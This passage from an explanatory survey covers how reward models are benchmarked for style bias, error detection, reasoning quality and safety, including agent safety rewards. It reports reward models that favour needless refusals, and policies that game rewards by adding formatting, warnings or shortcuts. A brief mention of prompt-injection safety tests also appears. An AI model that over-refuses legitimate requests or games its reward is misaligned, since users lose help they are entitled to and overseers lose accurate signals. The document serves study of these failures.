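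The method depends on the two policies producing the kind of response they are supposed to. If a supposedly good response is actually bad, its low score is correct, and training on it teaches the reward model a mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang didn't have people relabel the generated responses, but suggest doing so as an improvement. They don't claim that REFORM makes a reward model robust to every change. Retraining may create new weaknesses, which a developer could find only by repeating the search on the retrained model.

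## Catching small errors without being swayed by style

A stable reward model can still miss mistakes. Changing one word can make a correct answer wrong, and the score should then drop. Adding headings or three more paragraphs doesn't fix the mistake, so it shouldn't raise the score again. Stability tests such as reWordBench use changes meant to preserve the correct ranking, so they can't show whether a reward model detects changes that should reverse it.

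*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for small errors and style bias together. In its opening example, a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scores three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics.

| Response | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The cat illustrates quantum superposition | yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" instead of "superposition" | no | 4.47 |
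| The wrong sentence plus a remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | no | 4.66 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's scores for the first two responses give the longer, wrong answer a 54% chance of beating the correct one.

### Three styles and nine comparisons

On parts of the first RewardBench, a reward model can succeed by recognising which response comes from the stronger model. RM-Bench prevents this in its chat, code and maths parts by using GPT-4o to write both responses. For chat, Liu, Yao and colleagues showed GPT-4o many examples of sentences with one deliberate error, then had it insert errors into its own correct answers. Annotators checked both versions. For code and maths, the team sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until it produced both a right and a wrong solution. In one pair, the task is to round 14.5 to 15, but the rejected program calls Python's built-in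 rounding function, which returns 14. The benchmark also has a safety part and contains 1,327 prompts in total.

Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o produced the plainer versions by removing the formatting and then summarising the text. In chat, the concise responses average 40 tokens and the others between 350 and 490. Length varies much less in code, where the concise responses have about 500 tokens and the longest about 660.

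Three versions of each response give nine comparisons per prompt. A reward model that judges substance should satisfy

$$r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}^{s}) > r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}^{t})\quad\text{for all styles } s \text{ and } t$$

Easy accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which the chosen response has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average over the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy is the average over the three in which the rejected response has the more elaborate style.

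Suppose a reward model always prefers the longer style, and looks at the content only when the styles match, in which case it is right 80% of the time. Its accuracies would be:

| Chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| With Markdown | 100% | 100% | 80% |

A reward model with 100% easy accuracy, 80% normal accuracy and 0% hard accuracy averages 60%, the same as one that ignores style and is right 60% of the time in every cell. On a test without hard pairs, the first model would score 90%.

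A milder bias is even harder to see in the average. Suppose the score gap between the correct and the incorrect response consists of a quality gap $d$, a bonus $b$ for the more elaborate style, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The easy, normal and hard accuracies are then $\Phi(d+b)$, $\Phi(d)$ and $\Phi(d-b)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $d = 0.67$ and no style bonus, all three are 75%. A bonus of 1 changes them to 95%, 75% and 37%, which halves hard accuracy but only lowers the average to 69%.

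### How reward models scored in 2024

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, including these five:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
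| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

The paper's abstract reports that state-of-the-art models average 46.6% under style interference, but that figure is one model's accuracy on hard pairs, that of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the top 20 models scored above 50% on these pairs. Style interference was still widespread, and the last model in the table comes close to simply preferring the longer answer.

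BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average but opposite biases. SOLAR does better on hard pairs than on easy ones, so it seems to favour plain answers. High accuracy on hard pairs therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model ignores style. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better measure of the bias, and normal accuracy is a better measure of how well the model detects errors.

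Some reward models score correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep one from affecting the other. Nemotron's correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong responses only in the safety part. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared conventional reward models with policies trained by direct preference optimisation on the same four data sets. The average accuracy of the policies' implicit rewards was 2 to 5 points higher each time. This goes against the survey by Zhong and colleagues, which rates implicit rewards lower in general. The advantage disappeared without the policy's starting point as a reference, and on one data set, Nectar, the implicit reward had much lower hard accuracy (25.4, compared with 45.4).

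### Effects on trained policies

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested whether a style-biased reward model produces a style-biased policy. They used four Tulu 2.5 reward models, each with a policy trained on its scores by PPO, and measured how much each policy's Arena-Hard result changed when the evaluation corrected for length and Markdown. Policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy on chat depended less on style. But three of the four reward models had hard accuracies between 13% and 20%, so the trend rests largely on the fourth, which reached 53%.

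On tests of maths, code and safety, the correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the first RewardBench. These p-values are consistent with 12 data points, which fits four reward models and three kinds of task. Results from the same reward model aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Liu, Yao and colleagues also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, which may have raised RM-Bench's correlation.

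In best-of-N sampling from Tulu 2 13B, reward models with higher RM-Bench scores similarly chose better answers to coding and maths problems, though the paper shows this only in a chart, without a correlation coefficient.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, greatly improved on these results with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and better data. People checked preference pairs with search engines and by having code run, and language models labelled many more pairs with the human judgements as examples. The researchers repeatedly looked for new pairs similar to those that the current reward model got wrong. Most of the new models trained on 26 million pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reproduce the scores by difficulty:

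| Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| The same, trained on the 40-million-pair set | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

Even the smallest of these has a higher average than any reward model in the original study. The best scores almost as well on hard pairs as on easy ones, so it has little room left to improve on RM-Bench. The base model matters too, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama versions differ by 16 points on hard pairs.

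Generative reward models have also improved. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one to choose a few criteria, such as factual accuracy, and note possible problems on a first reading of each pair, then reread the responses to check those problems. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 85.9 on RM-Bench but took about 16 seconds per comparison, while two discriminative models took a quarter of a second or less. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5 with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but 84.2 with a much larger one.

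Small score differences between generative models mean little when the scores come from different papers. For example, RRM-32B scores 84.0 on RM-Bench in *Think Twice* but 73.1 in a 2026 paper on the reasoning of reward models.

### Taking the style bias out of the training data

Reward models learn to prefer long answers partly because people often choose them. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier work in which the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference data sets. They tried to remove the bias without collecting new data. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they estimated how giving it more weight would affect the reward model's loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. They then changed the weights to favour accuracy on hard pairs over accuracy on easy ones, reversed the labels of about 5% of the training pairs, and retrained the model.

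Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and normal accuracy from 70.6% to 69.1%. The new reward model was less biased but no better at spotting errors. Skywork-Reward-V2, however, did well at all three difficulty levels. The improvement on hard pairs is also somewhat inflated, because Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result.

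A cruder version, which gave less weight to pairs with a longer chosen response, overcorrected. Hard accuracy rose to 72.0% and easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, so the reward model now gave short answers higher scores. Its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the more selective weights in the same experiment.

### Finding the first wrong step

Small errors also matter in a chain of reasoning, where one wrong step can undermine the steps after it or, by luck, leave the final answer correct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. It covers only the first error because later steps are hard to classify. For example, if a solution wrongly concludes that x = 2, the next line may follow correctly from that false premise.

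The 3,400 solutions come from twelve Qwen and Llama models and cover problems from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the errors using reference solutions. Three experts first judged each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three experts agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. The benchmark may therefore leave out many of the subtlest errors.

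The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error, $a_e$, and on fully correct ones, $a_c$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e+a_c}$$

A model that labels every solution correct has $a_c = 100\%$ and $a_e = 0$, so it scores 0. A model with accuracies of 80% and 40% scores 53%, less than the ordinary average of 60%, because the harmonic mean penalises imbalance.

The experts found many solutions that reached the correct answer through a wrong step:

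| Source of the problems | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

A reward that checks only the final answer would count all of these as successes. The shares are for language models from 2024 and may differ for stronger ones.

Most of the process reward models available at the time did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better, as did a process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels. Many of the weaker models were trained on automatic step labels, which can mark a wrong step as correct when it happens to lead to the right answer.

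Detailed step supervision still seems to matter. In a later comparison on ProcessBench, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step supervision, performed best overall. A model trained on "pseudo labels", a less reliable substitute for step annotations, scored very low.

PRMBench, which Song and colleagues published in 2025, tests process reward models on different types of flaw. It has 6,216 problems and more than 83,000 step labels. Some solutions lack a necessary condition, and others contain a deceptive step that looks plausible but is subtly wrong. The benchmark also includes problems with several correct solutions, all of which a process reward model should accept. A model that marks any unfamiliar method as an error could do well on the deceptive steps but would do poorly on these problems. Song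 and colleagues found significant weaknesses in the process reward models they tested.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning of its own. Lai and colleagues tested for this by comparing reward models' explanations with those of Gemini 3 Pro. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use explanations from human experts instead. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, leaving out vague remarks. The reward model lists its five main reasons, and another language model matches them with the expert's points. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several. The resulting measure is

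$$\text{Rationale consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

where $H_k$ is the number of points the expert made about pair $k$, and $S_k$ is how many of them the reward model's reasons match, with partial credit.

In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert prefers the second of two responses because the first omits the game's name, exceeds the limit and uses hashtags. The expert also notes that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both choose the second response, but their explanations differ. o3's explanation includes a length check and mentions the missing name, and it matches three of the expert's four points. o3-mini's explanation cites the emoji and clear labels as strengths and matches none of the four.

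Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The highest rationale consistency among the 19 models was only about 0.4. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive alignment", but AI safety researchers usually reserve that term for a model that hides its real goals, and these results show no sign of an intention to deceive.

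A reward model gets no credit for a valid reason that the expert didn't mention, so the low scores also don't mean that 60% of the reasons were bad. The comparison between models is more reliable, since two different matching models gave almost identical scores, and the ranking was similar on creative writing with other annotators.

Training can worsen the reasons a reward model gives for its verdicts. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-OPD* that when the reward depends only on the verdict, good and bad critiques with the same verdict earn the same reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that this kind of training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

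They then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the expert's reasons, so a judgement needed both for a high reward. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost vanished. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test with difficult reasoning questions. A policy trained with this reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only version. On difficult general prompts, the difference was two points, within the margin of error.

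Rewarding the reward model only for its explanations did not work, because its verdicts began to contradict them.

### When style is part of quality

One objection to tests like RM-Bench is that people value clear formatting, so a reward model may be right to score it higher. Cooking instructions are easier to follow as a numbered list than as a long paragraph, and a detailed answer often contains more useful information. The expert in the advertising example counted hashtags as a fault, so format was part of that human judgement too. The damage from the crude length correction is further evidence that length is some indication of quality.

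RM-Bench doesn't penalise a preference for formatting as such, because it never compares two correct responses in different styles. A reward model that gives 3 points for correctness and up to 1 point for style would get every pair right, including the hard ones. It would fail only if style were worth more than correctness.

The objection is stronger for some chat pairs. A correct 40-token summary may be paired with an answer of almost 500 tokens that has one factual error. If the error is minor, some users would reasonably find the longer answer more helpful. The objection is weaker for maths and code, where the rejected solution gives the wrong answer or fails its tests. Yet Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had a hard accuracy of only 28% in maths and 31% in code.

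Even a reasonable preference for formatting can cause problems in training. A policy can add headings to every response much more easily than it can get more facts right, so it may increase its reward through style first. Added headings help with some prompts, such as a request for a technical guide, but look out of place in a message of condolence.

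## Telling safe responses from unsafe ones

A reward model should score a refusal above compliance when a user asks for bomb-making instructions, but not when a user asks about killing an enemy in a video game. A policy trained on these scores learns to refuse wherever refusals score higher. Testers usually report safety as a single percentage, which may reflect any of four abilities.

| Ability | What the model judges | Correct result |
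|---|---|---|
| Preferring refusal to harmful help | A refusal and a compliant response to a dangerous request | The refusal scores higher |
| Preferring help to over-refusal | A useful answer and a refusal of a safe request | The answer scores higher |
| Ranking harmless responses | Two harmless responses to the same request | The more useful one scores higher |
| Detecting harm | A single text | The model flags the text only if it is harmful |

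A model can have one of these abilities without the others. To choose the refusal, it may only need to recognise an apology at the start of a response. Detecting harm requires judging a single text on its own, which scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model don't allow. Suppose such a model scores bomb-making instructions at −1.0 and a refusal at 1.0. It then scores two harmless poems, written for another prompt, at −1.5 for the better one and −2.0 for the worse. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold that flags the instructions also flags both poems. This can happen because training doesn't determine the offsets between prompts.

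Some developers use a separate classifier to block a chatbot's unsafe outputs. Lambert and colleagues point out that a safety test may be unfair to a reward model designed to work alongside such a classifier.

### How the mix of test items affects the score

Suppose a safety test has 100 pairs in which the refusal is the better response and 25 in which the answer is. A reward model that always prefers refusal gets 100 of the 125 pairs right, so its accuracy is 80%. If the tester instead averages the accuracy of the two groups, the same model scores (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%.

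In general, if a share $w$ of the pairs call for refusal, then

$$\text{Accuracy} = w\,a_{\text{refuse}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{answer}}$$

where $a_{\text{refuse}}$ and $a_{\text{answer}}$ are the accuracies in the two groups. A reward model that is right 75% of the time in both groups scores 75% for any $w$. It loses to the always-refuse model when every pair counts equally and beats it by 25 points when the groups do.

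Three of the main benchmarks would reward constant refusal as follows, if every prompt counted equally:

| Test | Prompts to refuse | Prompts to answer | Score for always preferring refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 490 | 250 | 66% |
| RM-Bench | 284 | 157 | 64% |
| RewardBench 2 | 450 | 0 | 100% |

### RewardBench's refusal subsets

The Safety section of the first RewardBench has five subsets. Two of them, with 100 pairs each, contrast refusals with dangerous or offensive text. A third has 136 pairs based on questions from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of prompts that language models should refuse. The last two come from XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with safe ones that contain alarming words. The correct response is a refusal in one of these subsets, which has 154 pairs, and an answer in the other, which has 250.

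Lambert and colleagues publish the results by subset, which shows what kind of mistake each reward model makes. In the table below, the "should refuse" column combines the four subsets that call for refusal, and the last column weights refusing and answering equally.

| Reward model | Should refuse | Should answer | Published average | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92.2 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 89.7 |
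| Starling-RM-34B | 84.7 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 89.0 | 56.8 | 82.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 86.3 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 64.0 |
| Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | 50.6 | 90.4 | 60.2 | 70.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | 39.2 | 94.8 | 54.3 | 67.0 |

ArmoRM and Starling do well on both safe and dangerous requests. StableLM and Qwen often score a refusal above a helpful answer even when the request is safe, while Ziya and UltraRM often score harmful help above a refusal. UltraRM scored the refusal higher for only 18% of the dangerous requests. Lambert and colleagues attribute such results to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

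Qwen scores 16 points higher than Ziya on the published average. With equal weights, it scores more than 6 points lower than Ziya and comes last in the table. Neither average is wrong in itself, but a developer who wants to avoid over-refusal would choose differently from one who mainly worries about harmful help.

The published averages also seem to contain a mistake. They match the subset results only if the sizes of the two XSTest subsets are swapped, with 250 pairs that call for refusal and 154 that call for an answer. With the swapped sizes, a reward model that always preferred refusal would score 79%, not 66%. Using the sizes that Lambert and colleagues list would lower Qwen's average from 76.3 to about 71 and raise UltraRM's from 54.3 to about 58.

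Do-Not-Answer was difficult even for good reward models. ArmoRM scored 79.4 and Starling 61.8. Among the eight models whose detailed results the paper highlights, Qwen scored highest, at 90.4, but it was also the worst at accepting safe requests. A developer who looked only at this subset would therefore pick Qwen, the model most likely to teach over-refusal.

Training data can change these results considerably. Two versions of Zephyr-7B, which differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, scored 74.3 and 61.0 on the Safety section.

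### Safe and harmful prompts in RM-Bench

RM-Bench draws its safety prompts from the same sources as RewardBench but uses new responses. For the 157 safe prompts, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers. To get unnecessary refusals, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to refuse whenever it was unsure and to start with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". For the 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and a version of Llama 3.1 without safety restrictions wrote the harmful responses.

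An apology marks the wrong response to a safe prompt and usually the right one to a harmful prompt, so a reward model has to take the prompt into account to do well on both. However, it could succeed on the harmful prompts by recognising GPT-4o's writing, since a weaker model wrote the rejected responses. This shortcut doesn't help with the safe prompts, where GPT-4o wrote both responses.

Safety was the easiest part of RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.7 on it, compared with 60.6 on maths and 54.5 on code, and all of the top 20 reward models scored at least 78.9. A refusal differs from harmful instructions in almost every sentence, whereas correct and incorrect programs may differ in only one line. These scores are averages that include pairs in which the worse response has a more elaborate style, so the best reward models can evidently recognise a good refusal regardless of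 length and formatting.

### RewardBench 2 and requests a model should not fulfil

The 450 safety prompts in RewardBench 2 come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a language model should not simply fulfil. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response declines and mentions the risk of infection, while the three rejected responses give instructions.

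People disagree about what a chatbot should refuse, so Malik and colleagues left out several of CoCoNot's categories, such as subjective questions and requests that treat the chatbot as human. The rules for judging responses in the remaining categories sometimes allow a partial refusal.

Unsafe responses were hard to find because most recent language models refused when they should. Getting enough required adding models with weak safety training and using instructions that made other models comply. The rejected responses are therefore partly artificial, and a reward model may recognise them more easily than the mistakes of a well-trained policy.

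The two best reward models scored 96.9 and 96.7, a difference of one prompt out of 450. The top 21 models all scored at least 88.1, so this part of the benchmark can hardly distinguish between good reward models any more.

RewardBench 2 can't detect over-refusal. Each safety item has one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model with a strong bias towards refusal could get a perfect score. Developers who rely on the benchmark need a second test with safe prompts.

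A high overall average doesn't guarantee a high safety score. Of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, the one with the highest average was based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. It scored only 79.8 on safety, while those based on Llama or Tulu and trained on the same preference pairs scored between 82.7 and 89.8. Safety scores also depended on the preference pairs. Among reward models based on Tulu 3 8B SFT, the best one trained on the Tulu pairs scored 81.1 on safety and the best one trained on the Skywork pairs scored 88.0.

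### Degrees of harm in RMB

Unlike these tests, RMB covers the ranking of harmless responses. Its harmlessness set has 7,064 preference pairs and 1,677 best-of-N lists, built from 1,021 prompts in 12 harm scenarios. Zhou and colleagues dropped any prompt that Mistral-7B-Instruct, a fairly weak chatbot, handled safely.

In some pairs, the better response is obvious. In one, a user asks how to make a murder look like an accident. The chosen response is a short refusal, while the rejected one lists ways to do it, then adds that they are illegal and immoral.

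Other pairs contain two harmless responses, and the label favours the one that offers more guidance. In one, a user wants to find an ex-partner's new address and phone number. The chosen response warns about privacy and the law, suggests talking to a lawyer if the user has legitimate reasons, and recommends emotional support, while the rejected response is a one-line refusal. Zhou and colleagues also note that the best refusal depends on the subject. A request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, but someone who mentions self-harm also needs compassion.

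They tested 19 reward models and language-model judges. The table shows how pairwise accuracy varied among them in seven of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice (medical, legal, financial) | 65% | 85% | 92% |
| Non-violent crimes | 56% | 82% | 94% |
| Violent crimes | 50% | 80% | 96% |
| Privacy | 59% | 77% | 86% |
| Intellectual property | 59% | 77% | 86% |
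| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| Sexual content | 46% | 62% | 87% |

Zhou and colleagues call all the models generally weak on privacy and intellectual property. None scored above 86% on either, while the best models reached 94% to 96% on crimes. One likely reason is that whether a response does harm depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who owns a text or why someone wants an address.

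The average was much lower for sexual content, but some models did well. GPT-4o scored 81% and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B scored 87%, while InternLM2-20B-Reward and Eurus-RM-7B fell below 50%. Those below-chance results suggest that the two reward models often scored the explicit response higher. RMB counts erotica as harmful, but a developer who allows it for adults might consider that ranking correct. For that developer, the low score would reflect a difference in policy more than an inability to recognise sexual content.

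The mix of scenarios also matters. Sexual content, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation account for 38% of the prompts, and privacy for only 4%. A model's rank on one subject is often a poor guide to its rank on another. Zhou and colleagues found low correlations between specialised advice, privacy and the sexual scenarios, but very high ones among the sexual scenarios. A developer of a medical chatbot should therefore look at results for the relevant scenarios rather than the overall score.

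Some language-model judges did badly because of their own safety training. Zhou and colleagues report that these judges sometimes gave a neutral verdict instead of choosing a response. The harmlessness prompt may also have been confusing, since it told the judges to pick the response that better followed the user's instructions, while considering both harmlessness and helpfulness. For a harmful request, the response that follows the instructions is usually the wrong one. Malik and colleagues mention a related problem in RewardBench 2, where commercial models' safety filters may have blocked some test items.

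### Why people dispute graded labels

Human annotators matched 78.0% of RMB's harmlessness labels, compared with 89.1% for RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to RewardBench pairing a refusal with a harmful response, so annotators only have to decide whether to refuse. In RMB, they may have to decide which of two harmless responses gives better guidance, or which of two harmful ones is worse.

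Reasonable people could disagree about the ex-partner example. The chosen response mentions public records and private investigators, which could help a stalker. An annotator who thinks of that danger might prefer the flat refusal, but one who thinks of a parent with shared custody might not.

The annotators also used slightly different criteria from GPT-4 Turbo, which produced the labels. They saw the features GPT-4 Turbo had listed for each prompt, plus five more from Claude 3 Opus, and chose the five they thought mattered most.

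Careless annotation explains only part of the disagreement, because the annotators agreed with each other on 86% of the harmlessness judgements. If their mistakes were random, each of them would be right about 92% of the time. Their 78% match with the labels would then imply that about 83% of the labels are correct, or about 79% if Zhou and colleagues compared the labels with the annotators' majority vote. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they suggest that a perfect reward model might score no more than about 80% to 83% on these pairs.

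GPT-4o scored 81.4% on the pairwise harmlessness set, already about as high as the annotators' judgements would justify. In a separate sample, Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs on which all three annotators agreed, and their labelling method agreed with the annotators on 97.6% of those pairs. Most of the doubtful labels are therefore probably on pairs that people also find hard.

Graded labels are still useful despite lower agreement. A chatbot that answers every sensitive question with the same one-line refusal is safe but unhelpful, and refuse-or-comply labels alone can't distinguish it from a better one. Testers could report results for clear and disputed pairs separately to show whether a reward model misses obvious harm or only differs from GPT-4 Turbo on close cases.

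### Does a high score predict a safe policy?

Little direct evidence shows that a reward model with a high safety score produces a safe policy. Zhou and colleagues used AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, for the safety part of their best-of-five experiment, but show the results only in a chart. Every AdvBench prompt calls for refusal, so this test can't detect over-refusal.

Only RM-Bench compares its results with trained policies, whose safety Liu and colleagues measured with ToxiGen, a test of hateful text, and with XSTest. But the published correlation of 0.55 covers maths and code as well as safety, and is based on only four reward models. Some of RM-Bench's prompts also come from XSTest, so the benchmark could look more predictive than it would be for new requests.

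The best-of-16 experiment for RewardBench 2 included no safety test, so its correlation of 0.87 is not evidence about safe behaviour. Lambert and colleagues suggest using RewardBench to quickly check how a model behaves on safety, especially for policies trained with direct preference optimisation. This makes sense for these policies because the model being tested is also the chatbot people will use, but a model that prefers a refusal in a comparison won't necessarily write one.

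A reward model can pass a refuse-or-comply test and still teach a policy the wrong behaviour. Suppose it scores three responses to the question about the ex-partner's address like this:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| One-line refusal | 2.0 |
| Privacy warning with legal options | 1.2 |
| Instructions for tracking the person down | −1.0 |

A test that compares the refusal with the tracking instructions counts this as correct, but in training the policy would learn to give one-line refusals, even where RMB labels the more helpful response as better. The test would still count the item as correct if the reward model scored the middle response below the instructions.

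Policies can also produce responses that mix refusal and compliance, such as harmful instructions followed by a warning, and the test pairs may not include these. If a reward model treats the warning as a sign of safety, the policy could learn to add warnings instead of withholding the instructions. A good result on one test also doesn't necessarily carry over to another, since Reward Auditor found some reward models far less stable on RewardBench 2's safety pairs than on RM-Bench's.

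To settle the question, researchers would have to train policies with reward models of varying safety scores, then measure harmful compliance and over-refusal separately.

### Safety rewards for agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or changing files. It can do harm without writing anything harmful, so a reward based only on its final response can miss that harm. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole sequence of actions on four dimensions: whether the agent uses tools safely, whether it gives them safe and correct inputs, whether its response to the user is safe, and whether it completes legitimate tasks.

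GPT-5.1 writes a checklist for each task. Each item on it is either met or not, and computer programs check all of them except refusals, which a language model judges. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when the agent meets item $j$ of dimension $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the item's weight, the score for that dimension is

$$r_i = 2\,\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}c_{ij}}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}} - 1$$

and the total reward is the weighted average of the four scores. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to one client, and it sends the right contract to the whole mailing list. It gets 1 for choosing the right tool and 1 for a harmless final message. If the recipient has twice the weight of the attachment, the inputs score 2 × 1/3 − 1, or −0.33. If the agent meets half of the helpfulness items, that dimension scores 0. With equal weights for the dimensions, the total is about 0.42. A classifier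 that only looked for harmful text would find nothing wrong.

The developer can also make an item mandatory, so that failing it brings a penalty for the whole dimension. Other penalties apply when an agent runs out of space before finishing, or when it leaves out its reasoning, which it might otherwise learn to do as a shortcut.

Loye and colleagues tested the reward by training agents with GRPO, and compared it with two simpler rewards. The first, a set of rules adapted from 2025 work by Sha and colleagues, rewards an agent for refusing harmful tasks without using tools and for using any tool on safe ones, so an agent that calls an irrelevant tool on a safe task gets the same reward as one that completes it. The second, a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard, gives 1 for a safe result and −1 for an unsafe one. Each cell of the table shows the average risk on four agent safety tests, where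 lower is better, followed by the score on a test of ordinary tool use, where higher is better.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| Rules | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 24.6 / 0.0 |
| Safety classifier | 26.0 / 79.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | 20.7 / 0.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

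RUBAS reduced risk for all three agents and lowered the two Qwen agents' tool-use scores by only a few points. Its advantage over the rules was large for Qwen3-8B but only 1.6 points for Qwen3-14B. On one of the four safety tests, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions directly into the prompt, GLM's risk did not fall (69.5 before training and 69.8 after).

The GLM results also show why a risk score should be paired with a measure of usefulness. With the rules or the classifier, GLM was less risky than with RUBAS, but it could no longer use tools. Loye and colleagues treat these runs as failures, in which the agent repeated itself or made no tool calls. Like a chatbot that refuses everything, the GLM agent with the lowest average risk in the comparison, 6.9, was not useful. It was trained with direct preference optimisation and scored zero on tool use.

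Over-refusal is harder to rule out for the agents that still work. Of the 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 were harmful and only 118 were clearly benign, so an agent could learn to be too cautious. The tool-use test consists of ordinary function calls, so an agent could do well on it and still refuse safe tasks that sound dangerous.

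## The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request avoids harm but doesn't give the user what they asked for. People often say that reward models face the same trade-off, which can mean three things. It can mean that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some prompts, so that no response is best on both. It can mean that a reward model with a single score has to weight the two goals against each other. Or it can mean that reward models that judge helpfulness well tend to judge harmlessness badly.

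The bomb-making example shows that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some prompts, and combining them into one score requires deciding how much weight each gets. Neither fact shows whether reward models that are good at judging one are worse at judging the other; only test results can. A teacher, for example, can accurately judge both how fast and how carefully pupils work, even if the fast pupils are careless.

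### Training on one goal or on both

The idea of this trade-off goes back to Anthropic's early work on chatbots. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of preference pairs. For the first, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful response. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and marked the more harmful response. Reward models trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other, but one trained on both could do well on both. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two sets in the training data.

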